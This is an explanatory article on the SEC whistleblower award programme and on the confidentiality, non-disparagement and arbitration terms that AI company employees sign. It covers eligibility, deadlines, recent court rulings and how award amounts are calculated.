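# SEC whistleblower awards and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies

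## What are the SEC whistleblower programme and the non-disclosure agreement?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of investments, pays people whose information helps it punish violations of securities law. Congress set up this whistleblower programme in 2010, when it added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC owes an award only if the information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions above one million dollars. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects.

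A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract or contract clause that forbids someone from revealing specified information. Technology companies, including AI companies, routinely ask new employees to sign one. An engineer at an AI company may therefore have a financial reason to report the employer but also have signed a promise not to reveal much of what the report would contain. This conflict drew wide attention in 2024, when whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

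US law partly resolves this conflict in the employee's favour. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. But people who work on AI may have concerns unrelated to securities, or may want to tell someone outside the SEC, and the rule does not cover those cases.

### What the SEC regulates

A security is a financial claim that people acquire in the hope of a return, such as a share in a company, a bond or an option to buy shares. The shares and options that a start-up gives its staff as pay are generally securities. The SEC describes its mission as protecting investors, keeping markets fair, orderly and efficient, and helping businesses raise capital. Congress passed the two founding laws in 1933 and 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash. The agency summarises them as requiring companies that offer securities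 to the public to tell the truth about their business, the securities and the risks, and requiring people who sell and trade securities to treat investors fairly and honestly.

The SEC is not a safety regulator and does not decide whether an AI model is fit for release. It may have a case if a company misleads investors by telling them it ran safety tests that it never ran, but it may well not have one if the company sells a dangerous model and describes the danger to investors accurately.

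Most tips to the agency are about money. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers categorised 28 percent of their complaints as market manipulation, 27 percent as fraud in the offering of securities, 11 percent as corporate disclosures and financials, and 7 percent as crypto assets. These shares are rough, since two individuals sent about 12,000 of the year's roughly 27,000 tips.

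How much a company must tell investors depends on whether it is public or private. The SEC's *Public Companies* defines a public company as one with a duty to report to the public. A company takes on that duty by selling securities in a public offering, reaching a certain number of investors, or registering voluntarily. It must then publish audited annual accounts, quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. A company can take on the duty through growth alone, and the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* gives one threshold as more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders.

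A private company has no such duty, though it still sells securities. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets* (2024) describes these sales as private offerings, which are exempt from registration and mainly open to a narrower set of investors. Under Regulation D, a common exemption, the company may have to file a short notice but no substantive disclosure document, and the SEC warns that reliable information about such companies may be scarce.

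Some companies that build AI, such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are public, while a new AI laboratory normally starts out private and may stay so for years. Securities fraud is illegal at both public and private companies. But an insider at a private company has fewer published statements to compare with what they know, and one of the two main federal laws against retaliation mostly does not apply there.

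### From Enron to the 2020 amendments

That law came first, and it offered no money. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a senior employee of the energy trader Enron, tried to report accounting irregularities to the company's leadership. Enron's outside lawyers then e-mailed the company about the legal risks of dismissing employees who make such reports, and advised that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The e-mail appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), a report supporting a bill to protect them. Enron was bankrupt before the end of 2001. Watkins went to the authorities only after receiving a subpoena, and by then staff at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had allegedly shredded tons of documents.

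The committee blamed a "corporate code of silence". Several of its other examples rest on newspaper accounts of what employees alleged, but the lawyers' e-mail is direct evidence that a company in trouble looked into the consequences of firing an employee who had reported problems. The committee also argued that insiders are often the only firsthand witnesses to who knew what and when in a complex fraud, and that employees of public companies had only a patchwork of state laws to protect them.

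President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Corporate Accountability*). Section 806 bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

The SEC had been able to pay bounties for tips about insider trading since 1989. By March 2010 it had paid five people a total of $159,537 in seven payments, or about $32,000 each. The total comes from the SEC's own inspector general, and *Senate Report 111-176* cites it as a reason to create a new programme.

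The other reason was the SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying old investors "returns" from new investors' money. Harry Markopolos, a fraud examiner who had warned the agency about Madoff, testified to the Senate that whistleblower tips had exposed 54.1 percent of the frauds uncovered at public companies, while external auditors had exposed only 4.1 percent. These figures suggest that insiders see things auditors miss, but they leave out frauds that nobody uncovered and do not show that paying people produces more tips.

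The programme pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them because, according to the U.S. Senate report, reporting can amount to "career suicide" and a potential whistleblower needs to know in advance that the reward will be worth the risk. The report took a reformed programme at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, as its model and treated the guaranteed minimum payout as the critical component. Congress enacted the scheme on 21 July 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis.

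Dodd-Frank left the details to the SEC, and the hardest was whether employees should have to tell their company first. Internal compliance systems might weaken if staff could go straight to a government agency that pays, but a duty to report internally would have sent some whistleblowers to the people they suspected. The SEC received more than 240 comment letters on its proposal, plus about 1,300 form letters, and they were sharply divided on this point. The final rules, which took effect on 12 August 2011, did not require internal reporting but encouraged it (SEC, 2011). The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's own channels and reduce it if they interfered with them. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days (90 in the proposal) is treated as having gone to the SEC on the earlier date. This matters because the SEC pays only for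 original information (roughly, information it did not already have from another source), and someone else might report it to the SEC in the meantime.

The 2011 rules also treated people who had reported only inside the company as whistleblowers protected from retaliation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Somers had told senior management about suspected violations but had never told the SEC. Section 21F defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", so the Court held that Somers was not one (Vanatko, 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*).

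The SEC amended its whistleblower rules in September 2020 by a vote of three to two, according to the law firm summary BCLP's *SEC Amends Whistleblower Award Program Rules to Add Clarity, Efficiency and Transparency*. A single definition of "whistleblower" now covers awards, confidentiality and retaliation. To be protected from retaliation under Section 21F, a person must report to the SEC in writing before the employer retaliates (SEC, 2020). The amendments also made the maximum percentage the normal outcome for many smaller awards and let the agency permanently bar people who file three frivolous claims.

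### The contracts an AI employee may sign

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) at an AI company usually comes with the job offer and typically outlasts the employment. It tends to define confidential information broadly enough to cover source code, training data, research results, product plans and customers' data. Its main purpose is to protect trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Under US law, a company can lose legal protection for this information if it takes no reasonable steps to keep it secret, so asking staff to keep it confidential is a normal precaution and not in itself a sign that the company has something to hide.

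AI companies also have a security reason to keep some information confidential. Training a model is expensive and produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and could also try to remove its safeguards. The public has an interest in keeping the weights from people who would misuse them. The same is true of details about how a company protects the weights, or about a technique that reliably gets a model to give dangerous instructions. Even a strong supporter of whistleblowing would probably want an employee to keep this information secret.

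A broadly worded NDA covers not only the model weights but also a memo about a safety test that the company skipped. One remedy is a carve-out, which exempts reports to government agencies from the duty of confidentiality. KKC's *Dodd Frank Act*, a guide from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, says the SEC's rules prohibit companies from enforcing broad NDAs that limit employees' right to communicate with the agency.

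A departing employee may be asked to sign a second contract, the separation agreement. The company offers severance pay or continued rights to equity, and the employee usually gives up legal claims in return. Ending any dispute is a legitimate aim for both sides. The agreement often restates the old NDA and may add new promises, such as an award waiver, in which the employee gives up any right to a government whistleblower award. This waiver seems to protect no legitimate interest. The SEC pays awards from a fund of sanctions collected from wrongdoers, so an employee's award adds nothing to what the company owes.

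A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Companies want one to protect their reputation and to stop a private quarrel from continuing in public. If the promise is mutual, the departing employee benefits too. Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so the clause adds control over true statements and honest opinions. This makes it harder to defend than an NDA when the subject is a risk to the public.

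The last common term is an arbitration clause, in which both sides agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. It also keeps accusations out of public court records, which may suit the company more than the employee. Since 2010, Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley has made an advance agreement to arbitrate unenforceable if it would cover a retaliation claim under that section. Employees also cannot sign away their rights and remedies under the section as a condition of employment. Section 21F contains no similar ban on arbitration.

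### Five places to take a report

An employee who has found something wrong can report it to the company, the SEC, another government agency, Congress or the press. Federal securities law distinguishes among the outside recipients, though an NDA may treat them all alike.

| Who hears the report | Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley (mainly public companies) | Protection under Section 21F (any employer) | SEC award |
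|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor or the company's investigators | Yes | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Only if the employee also files with the SEC |
| The SEC | Yes | Yes, if in writing and before the retaliation | Possible |
| Another federal agency | Yes | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Only if the employee also files with the SEC |
| A member or committee of Congress | Yes | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Only if the employee also files with the SEC |
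| The press | Not on the list | None for the press contact itself | Only if the employee also files with the SEC |

Each "yes" in the Sarbanes-Oxley column applies only if the employee reasonably believes that the reported conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The Act does not cover a researcher who tells a senator that a model could help someone build a weapon but alleges none of these violations.

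Reporting inside the company does the least damage to confidentiality, because the information stays there, and it gives managers a chance to fix the problem. Vanatko cites SEC data showing that about 80 percent of the people who received awards in 2016 had already reported internally. The figure covers only award winners, so it does not measure how often internal reports resolve the problem or are ignored. Since *Digital Realty*, reporting only internally has been risky, especially at a private company. An employee who has told only a manager is not a whistleblower under Section 21F, and Sarbanes-Oxley usually does not bind private companies, so the employee usually has only state law for protection.

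Someone who reports to the SEC can qualify for an award and for the stronger federal protection. Section 21F also forbids SEC staff to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal the whistleblower's identity, with exceptions such as disclosure to a defendant in a public proceeding. A report to Congress or another agency does not count as a report to the SEC, even if it describes the same facts. Those bodies may still be a more natural audience for a worry about AI safety, since their interests extend beyond investors.

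Employees are most exposed when they talk to the press. The company's legitimate interest in confidentiality is strongest here because a published secret reaches competitors and hostile governments and cannot be made secret again. Talking to a journalist does not automatically rule out an award. Under the U.S. Code, information that comes exclusively from the news media is not original information unless the whistleblower was a source for it. The U.S. Senate report adds that if the media already had parts of a story and the whistleblower gave the SEC the critical parts, the SEC should pay according to the help it received.

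## Who can earn an award, and how does a tip become a payment?

Any individual may apply for an SEC award, including a foreigner, a customer or someone at a rival firm, but companies and campaign groups cannot. The applicant must have voluntarily given the SEC original information that led to a covered action, the SEC's name for an enforcement action that passes the one-million-dollar threshold. The applicant must also send the right forms on time.

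### Filing the tip

A whistleblower starts by submitting Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral") on the SEC's website or by post or fax, declaring under penalty of perjury that its contents are true to the best of their knowledge. Someone who first telephones or e-mails an SEC lawyer has 30 days from that contact to send the form. The rules excuse a late form only if the person filed within 30 days of learning of the requirement or hiring a lawyer, whichever came first, and the record clearly shows that they would otherwise qualify. The SEC's *Preliminary Summary Dispositions of the Office of the Whistleblower* (2025) includes the refusal of a group of joint claimants who had never filed a TCR.

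A whistleblower can file anonymously, but only through a lawyer. The whistleblower signs the form and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the client's identity and reviews the form. The lawyer keeps the signed original and sends the SEC a version with the lawyer's contact details, and SEC staff then direct their questions to the lawyer. The SEC must verify the whistleblower's identity before paying an award, but it still keeps the name from the public.

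### From the investigation to the payment

SEC staff read the tip and either close it or pass it to investigators. Investigations are confidential, so the whistleblower may hear nothing for years. If the SEC wins or settles a case and the sanctions are large enough, it posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website. The whistleblower then has 90 calendar days from the notice to claim an award on a separate form, WB-APP, because the original TCR does not count as a claim. Someone who filed a tip years ago therefore has to keep watching the list of notices. The SEC kept the 90-day deadline in force even during a government shutdown.

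Lawyers from the Office of the Whistleblower, the Division of Enforcement and the general counsel's office review the claims, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The staff then issue a preliminary determination recommending an award or a refusal. For claims with a plain defect, such as a late application, they can use a quicker procedure called a preliminary summary disposition. A refusal becomes the SEC's final order without a vote if the applicant does not object in time, as happened to one of several claimants in a September order from the SEC (2025). If the staff recommend an award and nobody objects, any commissioner has 30 days to ask for a review before the recommendation becomes final.

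| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Send Form TCR | 30 days after first giving the SEC the information |
| Go to the SEC after reporting inside the company | 120 days, to keep the earlier date |
| Claim an award | 90 calendar days after the Notice of Covered Action |
| Ask for the record behind a preliminary determination | 30 days after the determination |
| Object to a preliminary determination | 60 days after the determination, or after the record arrives |
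| Object to a preliminary summary disposition | 30 days |
| Petition a federal court of appeals | 30 days after the final order |

The last of these limits leaves little time to prepare. Lawyers for Desiree Fixler, a former sustainability chief at the asset manager DWS, filed her petition on 4 May 2026, 25 days after the SEC refused her an award (Kohn and Yoder, 2026). A court cannot change the size of an award between 10 and 30 percent, and it accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In *Pederson v. U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission*, Judge Smith (2025) upheld on that basis a finding that a company's outside patent lawyer had not supplied information jointly with another person.

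Even a successful claim may bring no money. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but paid nothing because it had collected nothing in the case.

### Voluntary, original and useful

A tip counts as "voluntary" only if the whistleblower submits it before the SEC asks them about the subject. Senior Circuit Judge Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, quoted the full rule, under which a request from Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or securities regulator, or an industry self-regulator has the same effect if it is part of an investigation. An informal request counts as much as a subpoena. An engineer who files a TCR about false revenue figures on Monday and gets a call from the SEC on Tuesday has acted voluntarily, but if the call comes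 first, the tip normally doesn't qualify. Questions from the company's own lawyers do not affect this, because the rule does not list employers.

Original information must be new to the SEC and come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. In fiscal 2025, colleagues who exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project met this requirement and received more than $4.5 million between them. Forwarding a newspaper article without adding anything does not meet it. Because analysis counts, someone who never worked at an AI company could qualify by testing its publicly available model and showing that the company had misstated the model's accuracy to investors.

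The information must also have led to the enforcement action. It can do so by causing the SEC to open an investigation, reopen an old one or look into new conduct, or by contributing significantly to an investigation already under way. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes an example of the latter, in which the whistleblower supplied "significant information" early in an investigation of a company that had misled investors about one unit's performance.

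An accurate, early tip can still fail to earn an award if investigators never use it. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2025) refused a claimant whose tip the staff had closed and never forwarded to the investigators. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, another unsuccessful claimant, whose tip nobody at the SEC had reviewed, argued that investigators had broken the agency's own manual by not searching the Tips, Complaints and Referrals (TCR) system. The SEC rejected the argument. An award depends on what the information contributed to the case, so a whistleblower can lose out because the agency overlooked the tip. This seems a particular risk for technical tips. If a tip describes a failed model evaluation but does not say which statement to investors was false, a securities lawyer has little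 reason to pass it on.

Information can also arrive too late to qualify for an award. National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial* (2026) criticises the denial of an award to someone who showed that a defendant in an SEC case had misrepresented their finances to evade sanctions. The evidence helped the SEC recover money that could go to harmed investors, but it came after the SEC had filed the case.

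### Lawyers, auditors, compliance staff and executives

Companies pay some people to find wrongdoing, and the SEC did not want to give them a reason to bypass the company when reporting it. What they learn in that role normally does not count as independent knowledge, so it fails the originality test.

To claim an award, officers, directors and partners can use what they saw for themselves, but not allegations that someone else brought to them or facts they learned through the company's system for catching violations. Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit cannot use what they learn in that job. The same restriction applies to outside firms hired for compliance work, internal audit or an investigation of possible violations, and to accountants carrying out an audit that securities law requires.

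All of them can still qualify if they reasonably believe that a report to the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, they become eligible 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If those people evidently knew already, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower received the information. Section 21F also denies auditors an award for information from a required audit if reporting it would bypass the steps that securities law requires when they discover illegal acts.

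The statute excludes staff of the SEC, the Justice Department and certain other regulators and law enforcement bodies. It also excludes anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. Someone who took part in the misconduct but has no such conviction can qualify, usually for a smaller award.

### A researcher, a lawyer and a contractor

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company runs tests that a new model fails, then reads an investor presentation saying that the model passed. If that statement violates securities law, the researcher has a good chance of qualifying for an award, because ordinary employees may use what they learn at work and testing a model is not usually considered compliance work. Eligibility is less clear for someone whose main job is to check that the company obeys AI regulations or its own published safety policy. That person could avoid the uncertainty by reporting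 internally and waiting 120 days. A vice president for safety probably counts as an officer, who could report their own test results at once but would need an exception to report a colleague's confession.

An in-house lawyer at the same company is in a much weaker position. Lawyers cannot use privileged communications or anything else they learn by representing a client, unless the SEC's rules for lawyers or their state's ethics rules permit the disclosure. The exception for people who wait 120 days does not cover legal confidences. The SEC's rules for lawyers allow some disclosures to prevent serious financial harm, but they mainly concern public companies. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, lets a lawyer break a client's confidence only in very narrow circumstances, chiefly to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so a fraud on investors would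 not normally qualify.

Courts can apply this rule strictly, as a 2024 case shows. Quimbee's case summary *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* describes a Florida in-house lawyer who learned that a man with no formal tie to the company had misappropriated money from a securities offering. The lawyer tipped off the SEC, which then brought a case against the company and some of its executives. Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024) reported that the appeals court upheld the refusal of an award because the lawyer had not made the tip to serve the client's interests. The lawyer therefore had no right to disclose the information, even though it was evidently useful.

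A contractor who labels training data or attacks a model to find its weaknesses can claim on the same terms as an employee. But if the company hired the contractor's firm to do compliance work or investigate suspected violations, the 120-day wait and the other exceptions apply. Outside evaluators who work for a government agency should check their contract, because under the rule that Judge Rogers quoted, a report is not voluntary if a contract with a federal authority requires the person to make it to the SEC. Few contracts for testing AI models are likely to contain such a term.

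### Telling the company first

An ordinary employee who reports a problem internally can go to the SEC at any time, and filing a TCR within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report. Suppose an engineer reports a problem to the company's compliance department on 1 March, a colleague tells the SEC about it on 10 April, and the engineer files a TCR on 15 June. Because the engineer filed within 106 days, the SEC treats the engineer's information as having arrived on 1 March, before the colleague's. The engineer would lose that date by filing after 29 June. The same 120-day limit applies to someone who first reports to Congress or another federal agency.

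The employee can also get credit for what the company finds. If the company investigates the complaint and gives its findings to the SEC, the SEC can treat the employee as the source of all of them, provided that the employee sends the SEC the information in the complaint within the 120 days. The employee's award claim can therefore rest on many more facts than the complaint contained.

Compliance staff must normally wait at least 120 days after reporting internally before going to the SEC, but they must go within 120 days to keep the date of their internal report. Taken literally, both rules can be met on only one day, so a compliance officer who waits any longer probably loses the earlier date.

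A woman who relied only on an internal complaint lost her case in May 2026. She had missed the 120-day deadline for going to the SEC and asked it to excuse her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). The SEC refused, and three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left that decision in place without a published opinion in *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

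### Telling a journalist first

Telling a journalist does not secure a whistleblower an earlier reporting date with the SEC, because the 120-day rule does not cover reports to the press. Once a story appears, the SEC may open an investigation and contact the source before the source has filed anything.

In the case that Judge Rogers decided in April 2026, a man had told the news media about misconduct at a large company, and the SEC opened an investigation after its staff read the reports. Within days a congressional committee asked him for an interview and documents. The SEC contacted him in the following months, and he filed a TCR more than eleven months after that. The SEC agreed that his information was original and had led to a successful action, but refused him an award because he had not come forward voluntarily. The court upheld this reading of the rule. It rejected his claim that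 the SEC was penalising speech to the press, since he could have told the agency first or told both at the same time.

He did win on one point. The SEC can make exceptions in the public interest, and he had asked for one, citing orders from 2014 and 2019 in which it waived the voluntariness requirement. The SEC dismissed his request in a footnote, so the court told it to reconsider and explain its decision properly. The court did not decide his larger argument, that "voluntarily" in the statute means "of one's own free will", because he had not raised it with the SEC. A later claimant who does so may get a ruling on it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave him until 20 November 2026 to seek review there (*John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026).

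The same appeals court ruled against another man in September 2026. He had tipped off a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and did not go to the SEC until its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, adds that the journalist helped bring the evidence to federal investigators, and that an SEC official urged the journalist to have the man file a complaint. The court accepted that his disclosure had started the investigation, but held, two to one, that his eventual submission had not contributed to the enforcement action.

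This reasoning is harsher than the reasoning in April. The April claimant failed because the SEC asked him first. On Jones's account, the September claimant failed because only what he personally gave the SEC counted, and by then it already had the substance from elsewhere. Jones, a former Florida official who is fighting her own whistleblower case, says the lesson is that whistleblowers must expose wrongdoing "in the correct order". That overstates it a little, since a source who spoke to a reporter in the morning and filed a TCR in the afternoon would very probably have avoided both problems. But people who turn to a journalist may not have consulted a lawyer, and so may not know the rule.

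The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, has also taken up the question and is not bound by the September ruling. The case concerns two people who published their findings online before filing TCRs. National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* explains that the SEC denied them awards because its staff had found the published reports independently. In its brief to the court, the National Whistleblower Center (2026), an advocacy group, argued that the SEC's position contradicts the plain meaning of its own regulations. The group has a reasonable point about incentives, since the SEC got its case from these people's work either way. The SEC's best answer is that Congress set up the programme to bring information directly to the agency, before someone else finds it or the agency has to look for it.

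### How often claims fail

In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 individuals and issued final orders denying them to 275. It said the usual grounds for denial were that the information was not provided voluntarily, was not original or was of no use in the case, or that the claimant had never submitted it to the SEC as the law requires. It did not say how many claims failed on each ground. In individual orders the SEC has also cited missed deadlines, sometimes along with another defect. In a December 2025 denial, it found that the claimant had applied late and that none of the information had helped the investigators.

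The ratio of nearly six refusals to each award does not give the odds for an insider with good evidence, because anyone can answer a public notice and some people claim awards in cases that have nothing to do with their tips. Nearly two thirds of the SEC's preliminary refusals that year went through the procedure for plain defects (198 preliminary summary dispositions, compared with 114 ordinary preliminary determinations recommending refusal). Troutman Pepper Locke saw refusals rising in 2025. Awards then recovered to more than double the previous year's, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

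In fiscal 2025 the SEC also barred five claimants from the programme under its rule against filing three frivolous claims. A claim counts towards the three if the person's tip has no plausible connection to the case. An honest whistleblower whose only claim fails would not be barred under this rule.

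## How is the size of an award calculated?

An award depends on two amounts of money that often differ: what a court or the SEC orders the wrongdoer to pay, and what the authorities manage to collect. The amount ordered decides whether the SEC owes an award at all, and the amount collected limits how large the award can be. Call the sanctions ordered S, the sanctions collected C, and the total of all awards in the case A:

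- If S is more than $1 million, A lies between 0.10 × C and 0.30 × C.
- If S is $1 million or less, A is zero.

Sanctions here include penalties, disgorgement (repaid gains) and interest. Under the U.S. Code, money the wrongdoer pays into a fund for harmed investors also counts.

Once sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, the award percentage applies to every dollar collected, not just to the part above $1 million, as people sometimes assume. If the SEC collects $2 million, the awards can total up to $600,000, twice what that misreading would give. A whistleblower, who has no say in the settlement amount, gets nothing from a settlement of exactly $1 million but is entitled to at least $100,000 if the settlement is one dollar higher and the company pays in full.

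### Reaching the threshold

The SEC adds together the sanctions from all judgments and orders in the same action, even if they were imposed on different defendants or on different days. In the case behind an SEC award of July 2026, a court had entered separate judgments against a company, three individuals and several other parties, and the sanctions counted as one total. Under Rule 21F-4(d), the SEC also treats its own separate proceedings as one action if they arise from the same core of facts. If it fines an AI company $700,000 and its founder $400,000 in separate cases over the same false claim, the combined $1.1 million passes the threshold.

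The SEC may leave some sanctions out of the total if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing. Rule 21F-16 excludes sanctions that the whistleblower personally has to pay, and sanctions on a company that rest substantially on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. If a founder planned a fraud and then reported it, there could be little or nothing left to count.

The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) made money from two more kinds of settlement eligible for awards. The first is money paid to the Justice Department under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree to hold off charges against a company if it pays and reforms. The second is money from settlements that the SEC reaches outside formal proceedings. The SEC reasoned that Congress had not meant whistleblowers to lose out because of the procedure the government chose.

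### Other agencies' cases and other claimants

Money that another authority collects in a related action can increase a whistleblower's award, but it does not count toward the threshold for the SEC's own case. A related action is a case that the Justice Department, certain regulators, an industry self-regulator or a state attorney general (in a criminal matter) brings based on the same original information. The SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what that authority collects, and it may choose a different percentage from the one in its own case, according to FindLaw's *Amount of award*.

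The award for a related action can be much larger than the award for the SEC's own case. The whistleblower in the July 2026 award received just over $18,000 from the SEC case and more than $150,000 from another agency's case. A second claimant missed the 90-day deadline in the SEC case by 50 days and so lost any claim to an award from either case. The SEC does not pay for a related action if it decides that another agency's award programme is more appropriate, although its *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2022) widened the range of related actions it can pay for.

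When a case has several successful claimants, the SEC sets a percentage for each, and together their awards must come to between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* gave three claimants in one case about $110,000, $270,000 and $190,000. The SEC blacked out the percentages, as it usually does, but the total of $570,000 implies that it had collected between $1.9 million and $5.7 million.

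### What raises an award

The SEC chooses the percentage by judgement, without a points system. *Criteria for determining amount of award*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, limits it to considering seven factors: four that can raise an award and three that can lower it.

The size of an award usually depends most on how significant the information is. The SEC calls significance a "critical driver" of the percentage and often divides an award by comparing what each person supplied and when. It pays more for reliable, complete information that saves investigators work and for information that supports several of the charges.

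The SEC also rewards help after the first tip, such as explaining complicated transactions, identifying witnesses or persuading others to cooperate. An AI engineer who could show investigators which test results contradicted specific sentences in an investor presentation would presumably do well on both significance and assistance. The SEC also considers unusual hardship under the assistance factor. In fiscal 2025, joint whistleblowers who met enforcement staff many times shared about $12 million, and some of them had suffered for reporting.

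The "law enforcement interest" is the SEC's interest in deterring violations. It may be high if investors are still losing money, if the misconduct is widespread in an industry, or if part of it took place abroad, where the SEC would struggle to find it without help. If an employee's internal complaint leads the company to report itself, the SEC may reward the company with lower sanctions. This would also shrink the award, which is a percentage of the sanctions, so the SEC can choose a higher percentage under this factor to compensate.

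Internal reporting is the last of the four. Helping with the company's own investigation counts towards it too.

### What lowers an award

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, was involved in the misconduct, or interfered with the company's internal reporting systems. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference.

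The rule sets no number of months after which a delay becomes unreasonable. The SEC considers whether the person knew the facts and failed to act, whether they came forward only after hearing of an investigation, and whether they had a legitimate reason to wait. In one July 2026 case, the SEC awarded about $3.5 million but objected that the whistleblower had waited at least 27 months. For about a year of that time, the whistleblower had known about the programme and had a lawyer.

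Involvement in the misconduct can reduce an award even if it was not deliberate fraud. One financial adviser put clients into an investment that turned out to be part of the misconduct, and earned higher fees as a result. The SEC accepted in April 2026 that the adviser had not knowingly profited and had also lost money. The adviser had reported the concerns internally but waited about 33 months to go to the SEC. The SEC awarded just over $300,000, counting both the involvement and the delay against the adviser. The whistleblower in the July case with the larger related action was more clearly at fault, because they recognised signs of fraud and willingly took part anyway.

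Reporting internally can raise an award while delay can lower it, and the case of Michael Bacon involved both. Bacon was chief security officer at Wells Fargo, where staff trying to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' permission. He reported the problem inside the bank, left in 2014 and went to the authorities after the scandal broke in 2016. According to American Banker's *SEC slashed offer to Wells Fargo whistleblower by $125M*, the SEC proposed an award of $179.5 million in July 2024, and Bacon accepted. The SEC never made that offer final and cut it to $54.5 million in May 2025. Bacon is now challenging the reduction in court.

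The SEC gave Bacon credit for reporting directly to senior management, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. But it also held against him that he was a senior employee who had received confirmation of the wrongdoing and still did not tell the agency. Bacon's lawyer told American Banker that people who go to their employer first cannot know whether the SEC will reward them for it or penalise them for the delay. The SEC has a fair argument that investors kept losing money while it knew nothing. But a $125 million reduction is hard to reconcile with its encouragement to report internally, and the lawyer says the SEC has kept changing its reasons. A court cannot revise a percentage within the legal range, so Bacon will probably need to show that the SEC made a legal error, not just that the award is too low.

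An ordinary employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days will probably get credit for the internal report, with little risk that the SEC will reduce the award for delay.

The SEC can change the amount its staff recommends even if the whistleblower accepts it. The whistleblower in the $3.5 million case had not contested the recommendation, but the commissioners set a different amount, presumably a lower one. The SEC also departed from its staff's recommendation in another July 2026 case, where it awarded about $1 million and found unreasonable delay. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's orders, concluded that the SEC was increasingly willing to reduce awards for unreasonable delay.

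### The presumption of 30 percent

Awards are more predictable in smaller cases. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that it will pay the full 30 percent if that comes to $5 million or less, which means the total collected can be at most about $16.7 million. That total includes money from related actions and money the SEC reasonably expects to collect later, so a small first instalment does not bring a large case under the presumption.

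A whistleblower loses the presumption by being involved in the misconduct, interfering with internal systems or unreasonably delaying their report, although the SEC can overlook delay in limited circumstances. The SEC can also withhold the presumption if the person gave only limited help, or if paying the maximum would conflict with the public interest, investor protection or the programme's aims. Without the presumption, the whistleblower can still receive an award, but the SEC weighs the seven factors and can choose any percentage from 10 to 30.

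If several claimants succeed and at least one meets the conditions, the SEC divides a total award of 30 percent among them. One claimant's delay can then reduce that person's share without reducing the total.

The presumption covers most successful whistleblowers, since nearly 75 percent of earlier awards were below $5 million, according to the SEC. It probably changed the amounts less than this suggests, because nearly two thirds of awards were already at or near the maximum. By the end of July 2020, the SEC had made awards in 74 enforcement actions, with 31 at the maximum and another 16 between 25 and 29 percent. The main benefit was that people deciding whether to risk their careers could better estimate the payment.

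Because of this boundary, a larger case can lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower whose case brings in $16 million can expect $4.8 million under the presumption. If the case brings in $20 million, the award can be anywhere from $2 million to $6 million, and the SEC has not promised that it will exceed $4.8 million. An award of 15 percent would be $3 million.

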